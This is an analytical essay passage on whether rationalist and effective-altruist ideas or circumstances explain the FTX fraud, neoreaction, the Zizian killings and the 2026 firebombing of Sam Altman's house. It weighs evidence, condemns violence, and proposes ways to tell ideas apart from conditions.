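Bankman-Fried owned both FTX, where customers deposited money to trade, and Alameda Research, a trading firm. FTX's software exempted Alameda from the limits on other customers, so Alameda could withdraw more than its own balance by drawing on their deposits. It spent this money on investments, property, political donations and charity. When cryptocurrency prices crashed in mid-2022 and Alameda's lenders asked for their loans back, it repaid them with customers' money too. That November, customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and FTX was missing about $8 billion. A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of seven counts of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison, after which he appealed.

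Critics blame risk neutrality, which means judging a bet only by its expected value, however likely a loss is. In an interview eight months before FTX's collapse, the economist Tyler Cowen described to Sam Bankman-Fried a game with a 51 per cent chance of doubling the world and a 49 per cent chance of destroying it, and Bankman-Fried was willing to keep playing. Each round multiplies the expected value by 1.02, so ten rounds raise it by about 22 per cent. But the chance that the world survives ten rounds is 0.51 to the tenth power, or about one in 840.

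Most investors avoid ruin by betting only part of what they have. At these odds, the stake under a standard formula, the Kelly criterion, is 2 per cent of one's wealth. Bankman-Fried wrote in 2020 that he would bet much more than the Kelly amount, because he meant to give the money away and the world's problems were large enough to absorb nearly any amount.

Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and pleaded guilty, testified that Bankman-Fried saw no place in his utilitarianism for rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal". She said she had gradually become comfortable with things she would never have expected to do, such as sending lenders false accounts. Her hope for a lighter sentence is a reason for caution, but her testimony is still the best evidence that the ideas mattered, because it describes them changing somebody's behaviour.

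A crude calculation does favour the theft. Suppose that he stakes $8 billion of customers' money on a 51 per cent chance of winning another $8 billion for charity, and that a dollar does ten times as much good in charity as in a customer's pocket. Measured in customers' dollars, the win is worth $80 billion and the loss $8 billion, so the expected gain is about $37 billion. But if losing also costs charities more than about $7.5 billion in future donations, even a risk-neutral person should refuse the bet. His fortune peaked at an estimated $26 billion, and he had promised to give nearly all of it away. If he had applied his own method fully, he would probably have concluded that he should not steal. But someone who has given up the rule against stealing has nothing else to stop him when he miscalculates.

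The business conditions at FTX would have tempted anyone, whatever their philosophy. FTX operated from the Bahamas without a functioning board, and for a time customers sent their deposits to Alameda's bank account. John Ray, who took over the bankrupt company and had earlier handled Enron's bankruptcy, said he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls". The founders of Celsius and Terraform, two other cryptocurrency companies that failed in 2022, later pleaded guilty to fraud, and neither had anything to do with effective altruism. By the summer of 2022, Alameda's owners, like those of a failing bank, also had little more to lose from a desperate bet. Economists call making such a bet gambling for resurrection, and many American savings banks did it in the 1980s.

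So the conditions were enough to produce a fraud of this kind. The ideas better explain the size of the bets and why employees who had come to do good went along with them. They also explain some of the trust people placed in Bankman-Fried, since effective altruists held him up as a model and he had promised to donate $26 billion. Days after the collapse, he told a Vox reporter that much of his talk about ethics had been a front, though he later said he had meant something narrower. If his first account was true, the ideas served less to motivate him than to win people's trust.

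### Neoreaction

Neoreactionaries want to replace democracy with the rule of one person. Their best-known writer is Curtis Yarvin, a programmer who began a blog under the name Mencius Moldbug in 2007. He proposed that companies should run countries. Shareholders would choose a chief executive, and residents who disliked the service could move to a competing country. Nick Land, a British philosopher, gave the movement its other name, the Dark Enlightenment, in 2012. The movement was obscure and mostly online for years, but Vice-President JD Vance has since cited Yarvin with approval.

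Critics here blame the rationalist habit of following an argument to any conclusion, including on subjects that other forums avoid, such as inherited differences in intelligence. Rationalist and neoreactionary circles did overlap. Yarvin commented on *Overcoming Bias*, LessWrong's predecessor, and debated Robin Hanson in person in 2010. Michael Anissimov, who had handled publicity for MIRI, became a neoreactionary. In 2013 Scott Alexander published a long, sympathetic explanation of neoreactionary beliefs and then a long rebuttal. The explanation probably introduced the beliefs to some readers who would never have encountered them otherwise.

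LessWrong can't have produced the movement, though, because Yarvin's blog is two years older than the forum. Land's main ideas are older still. In the 1990s he described the history of capitalism as an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence, and he sided with the AI.

In a 2016 survey of LessWrong and related sites, only 28 of 3,060 respondents (0.9 per cent) called themselves neoreactionaries. The respondents were volunteers, and some people may have held such views but disliked the name. That small share could also be far above the national average. If one American adult in 10,000 would have chosen the label (an invented figure), neoreactionaries were about ninety times as common in the survey as in the country. The survey is therefore good evidence that few rationalists were neoreactionaries, but it is no evidence that they played only a small part in the movement.

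Viewpoint Magazine's *The Darkness at the End of the Tunnel* (2017), by Shuja Haider, connects neoreaction with capitalism instead. *In its house at R'lyeh, dead AI waits Deep Dreaming* (2018), a post recommending the essay on the forum MetaFilter, lists among the essay's themes a superintelligence imagined as a vengeful god, "superrich supercapitalist super-villains" and AI that widens the gap between classes. This reading is partisan, but it fits Land, who himself equated capitalism with AI, and Yarvin's programme, which treats a country as a firm and its citizens as customers. Yarvin keeps liberalism's private property and competition but discards its equal rights and elections.

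Thiel's funding supports Haider's reading up to a point. e-flux's *On the Unhappy Consciousness of Neoreactionaries* notes that Thiel backed Tlon, Yarvin's software company. Thiel also donated to MIRI, so he supported both the leading neoreactionary and the leading opponents of superintelligence. But Yarvin has argued that there is no AI risk, and Land looks forward to superintelligence, so the fear of AI is unlikely to be the source of their politics. The forum seems to have given neoreaction some early readers, and wealthy people who liked the idea of government by chief executives gave it much of its later importance.

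### High-control groups

In the 2025 Asterisk essay *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, Brennan draws on interviews and counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs in the rationalist community, including two that ended up dealing with demons. As a member of the community, Brennan could reach people who might have avoided an unfriendly journalist, but a member may also judge the community kindly. One of the groups was Leverage Research, where employees underwent an intense "debugging" of their minds. Ian Leslie compares this to Scientology in his newsletter, The Ruffian.

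The most notorious group is the Zizians, named after Ziz LaSota, a blogger whom outsiders often describe as its leader. People connected with it do not use the name or agree that they are a group. Six people have died in violence linked to them:

- In November 2022 several tenants allegedly attacked Curtis Lind, a landlord in Vallejo, California, with knives and a sword. He survived and shot one of them dead. Prosecutors charged two others with murder over that death, on the theory that they had provoked the shooting, and their trial is due in January 2027.
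- At the end of 2022 someone shot a couple in their Pennsylvania home. Prosecutors charged their daughter with both murders in June 2026.
- In January 2025 someone stabbed Lind to death before he could testify. Prosecutors charged a 22-year-old data scientist.
- Three days later a shootout in Vermont killed a Border Patrol agent and one of the Zizians. The surviving suspect has pleaded not guilty, and federal prosecutors want the death penalty.

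Writers who blame ideas usually point to timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's proposal that an agent should choose as if it were deciding for everyone who reasons the same way. The theory implies that if people can predict you will never give in to blackmail, they gain nothing by threatening you, so you should refuse even when refusing would harm you more than paying. The Zizians took this to mean that they must absolutely resist anything they considered a wrong.

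The theory doesn't support that conclusion. Suppose giving in to a threat means losing 10 and fighting it means losing 100. A policy of always fighting is better only if it deters more than nine threats in ten, and it can deter only people who know about it and can still change their minds. A landlord who wants his rent, or a police officer at a traffic stop, doesn't know which decision theory the other person follows. Demanding rent also isn't blackmail. So if the charges are true, the killings would have been based on a misreading of the theory, although only rationalists were likely to have read it.

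The Torment Nexus' *How did Rationalism lead to the creation of a murder cult?* quotes the journalist Max Read, who traces the tendency to form cults to "the whole Rationalist program". Brennan, too, thinks some of the danger comes from taking ideas seriously and feeling personally responsible for acting on them. A person who believes the world is about to end, and that a few clever people can save it, has a reason to tolerate a demanding leader.

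The material circumstances were also bad. LaSota moved to the San Francisco Bay Area hoping to work on these problems and found the housing too expensive. She and some friends lived on sailboats, then on an old tugboat they could not maintain, and eventually in trailers and converted trucks on Lind's land. They allegedly stopped paying rent during the pandemic, and he sued them for it. Few organisations offered the work she wanted. One of them, the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on clear thinking, stopped inviting her after staff complained about her behaviour. One of its employees said that she recruited vulnerable and isolated people. Two of her associates later cut off all contact with their friends.

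High rents are hard to use as evidence against market society, because free-market economists blame them on Californian rules that stop people from building. High rents also explain only the tenants' dispute with their landlord, not the sword attack that followed, since tenants and landlords quarrel in every expensive city and such attacks are very rare.

The best evidence for the influence of ideas is the case of the data scientist accused of murdering Lind. According to The Ruffian, he had never met LaSota but had read her blog. If the charge is true, his motive was not dependence on her for a home or an income. In a statement he dictated from jail to Yudkowsky, who refused to read it, he described himself as a former follower.

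Brennan's comparison of rationalist groups, however, suggests that their shared ideas are not the cause. Ground News' *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* reproduces a passage from the essay saying that groups tend to work well if they learn programming, write papers for the public or build a giant dome in the desert. They tend to go wrong if they spend their time on very long conversations about psychology and relations within the group. Members of both kinds of group had read the same essays and often lived in the same city, so their shared beliefs can't explain the difference. A group that writes software finds out when it is wrong because the program fails, but a group exploring its members' minds has no comparable test. Still, groups may turn to these long conversations because they are already in trouble.

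### The firebomb at Sam Altman's house

At about 3:45 a.m. on April 10, 2026, someone threw a lit Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. It bounced off, and guards put out the fire. Less than two hours later, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly struck the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building and kill anyone inside. Metro Weekly's *Sam Altman’s Home Firebombed, Then Shot At Days Later* (2026) describes a three-part document he was carrying. It threatened AI executives and investors, warned that AI would wipe out humanity, and told Altman that if he survived, he should take it as a divine sign to redeem himself. Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026) reported for the Associated Press that court documents quote the phrase "our impending extinction".

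Moreno-Gama faces federal explosives charges and state charges that include the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard. He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. In July a judge set his preliminary hearing for August 19, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). In June, Maxwell (2026) reported in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that police wanted to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to request a late checkout, and that they thought she might be a co-conspirator. The request is weak evidence of a plot.

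Two days after the firebomb, somebody apparently fired a gun from a car outside the same house. Police arrested two people and released them without charge. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman House Attack Case* (2026) reports that by late April investigators had not determined whether the shot was aimed at Altman or was connected to the first attack. The shooting is therefore not evidence about the effects of extinction warnings.

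The case against the ideas is that they can be used to justify violence. If Altman is about to get everyone killed, and people may use force to defend themselves against a killer, then they may use force against Altman. Moreno-Gama's document seems to follow this reasoning. According to The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing*, it says that anyone who urges others to kill "must lead by example".

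PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, condemned the attack. Yudkowsky had already responded in 2023 to accusations that his article about airstrikes on data centres licensed violence. He wanted states to enforce a treaty with lawful, predictable force. He argued that violence by individuals would not stop AI, because OpenAI would replace a murdered chief executive within days and its rivals would keep building. It would also turn the public against anyone who had given the same warning about AI.

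This argument is sound, but it depends on the consequences, so a person who expects different ones can reject it. A flat rule against murder is harder to get around. Bankman-Fried's contempt for the rule against stealing shows much the same weakness. Movements that ask their members to calculate consequences especially need to forbid some acts regardless of the result.

Moreno-Gama's public defender blames illness for the attack. She says that he has a history of autism and mental illness, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, and she told reporters in July that he had been suffering from acute psychosis. He had first seen a psychiatrist that February, Courthouse News reports, but the prosecution complained that most of the doctor's report it received was blacked out, so outsiders cannot yet judge this explanation. The travel from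 Texas and the list of executives' names and addresses suggest planning, but a psychotic person may still be able to plan.

Newsday (2026) reports that his lawyer also said he had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures" against the danger. If so, he knew the movement's peaceful programme and supported it for a time. Something other than the argument about extinction must then have changed before the attack.

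Other beliefs have accompanied very similar attacks. In June 2025 a man threw two Molotov cocktails at a march for Israeli hostages in Boulder, Colorado, killing an 82-year-old woman. He pleaded guilty to state charges and is serving life in prison (Boston 25 News, *Man accused of Colorado demonstration attack to change plea*, 2026). Two weeks after the attack on Altman's house, a man allegedly stormed the White House correspondents' dinner with guns and knives in an attempt to kill Donald Trump. The man, who has not yet stood trial, had sent relatives a denunciation of the administration's policies, according to *September 2027 trial date set for man charged* (Kunzelman, 2026).

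These comparisons suggest that ideas influence whom an attacker chooses more than whether someone becomes an attacker. Without the fear of extinction, Moreno-Gama is very unlikely to have picked Altman's house. It is impossible to know from one case whether he would have attacked someone else or no one.

### Separating ideas from conditions

A first question is whether rationalists do more harm than other people. Leaving out the two Zizians who died, the group's associates are under suspicion for four killings. If there are 10,000 rationalists (nobody has counted them), one would expect five to seven killings among them over ten years at the recent American murder rate of about five to seven per 100,000 people a year. Four would not be above average, but well-paid programmers kill far less often than the average American, so four may still be too many. All four cases, however, involve one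 circle of perhaps a dozen people, in which the expected number over three years is about 0.002, so most rationalists evidently do not share whatever went wrong there.

There is no comparable figure for high-control groups. People hear about such a group mainly when it collapses or someone dies, and a new group may be unknown to outsiders. Half a dozen among several thousand people may be a high rate, but nobody can tell without investigating yoga studios, churches and start-ups just as thoroughly.

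A better test compares rationalists in different places and different groups in the same place. The rival explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Rationalists outside the Bay Area | Close-knit Bay Area groups with other beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| The ideas are enough | As much harm | Little harm |
| The conditions are enough | Little harm | As much harm |
| Both are necessary | Little harm | Little harm |

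The Bay Area has long had dangerous groups that were not rationalist. The Symbionese Liberation Army, a revolutionary group, murdered Oakland's school superintendent in 1973. The Peoples Temple, a socialist church, had its headquarters in San Francisco before more than 900 people died at its settlement in Guyana in 1978. In 2025 a jury convicted two leaders of OneTaste, a San Francisco company that sold courses in "orgasmic meditation", of conspiring to force people to work. These cases count against the idea that a group needs rationalist beliefs to become dangerous. The two from the 1970s also count against high rent as the main condition, because housing was far cheaper then. The region's appeal to young people who have left their families to look for a new way of living may matter more.

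Rationalists meet in London, Berlin and dozens of other cities, but the troubled groups that journalists have described were mostly in or near the Bay Area, which suggests that the ideas alone don't cause the harm. However, the most committed rationalists tend to move to the Bay Area, so those who stay in Berlin may hold the ideas less strongly. The United States allocates many of its skilled-worker visas by lottery, so a study could avoid this problem by comparing rationalists who won the lottery with those who applied and lost. The two groups should have had much the same beliefs and temperaments when they applied. If the winners more often ended up in high-control groups, the place must have contributed.

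Both tests could also mislead if the ideas attract people who were already at risk. Brennan has borrowed the sociologists' term "cultic milieu" for people who distrust authority, want to work everything out for themselves and enjoy secrets. Such people may become rationalists for the same reasons that others take up astrology. On this account, they would have been just as likely to join something dangerous, though perhaps something different, if Yudkowsky had never written anything.

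Another possibility is that the ideas and the conditions do harm only together. Children with phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder, suffer brain damage on an ordinary diet but not on a special one, while other children eat the ordinary diet safely. The damage can't be divided between the gene and the food, because removing either prevents it. FTX may be a similar case. Moskovitz accepted effective altruism and committed no fraud, and plenty of people ran lightly regulated exchanges without stealing billions. A risk-neutral owner with no board and free access to other people's deposits may have been much more dangerous than his beliefs or his opportunities alone would suggest.

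No single version of the social explanation covers every case, because the conditions differ. Moreno-Gama lived in Texas and depended on nobody in AI safety for a job or a room. Bankman-Fried was wealthy. But if circumstances and beliefs together cause the harm in high-control groups, it could be reduced by changing people's circumstances, which is easier than changing their convictions. Brennan recommends regular checks against the outside world. Employers could also choose not to house their staff, and donors could pay a few months' living costs for people who want to leave a group. These measures would cost little and would not require anyone to give up a belief about AI.
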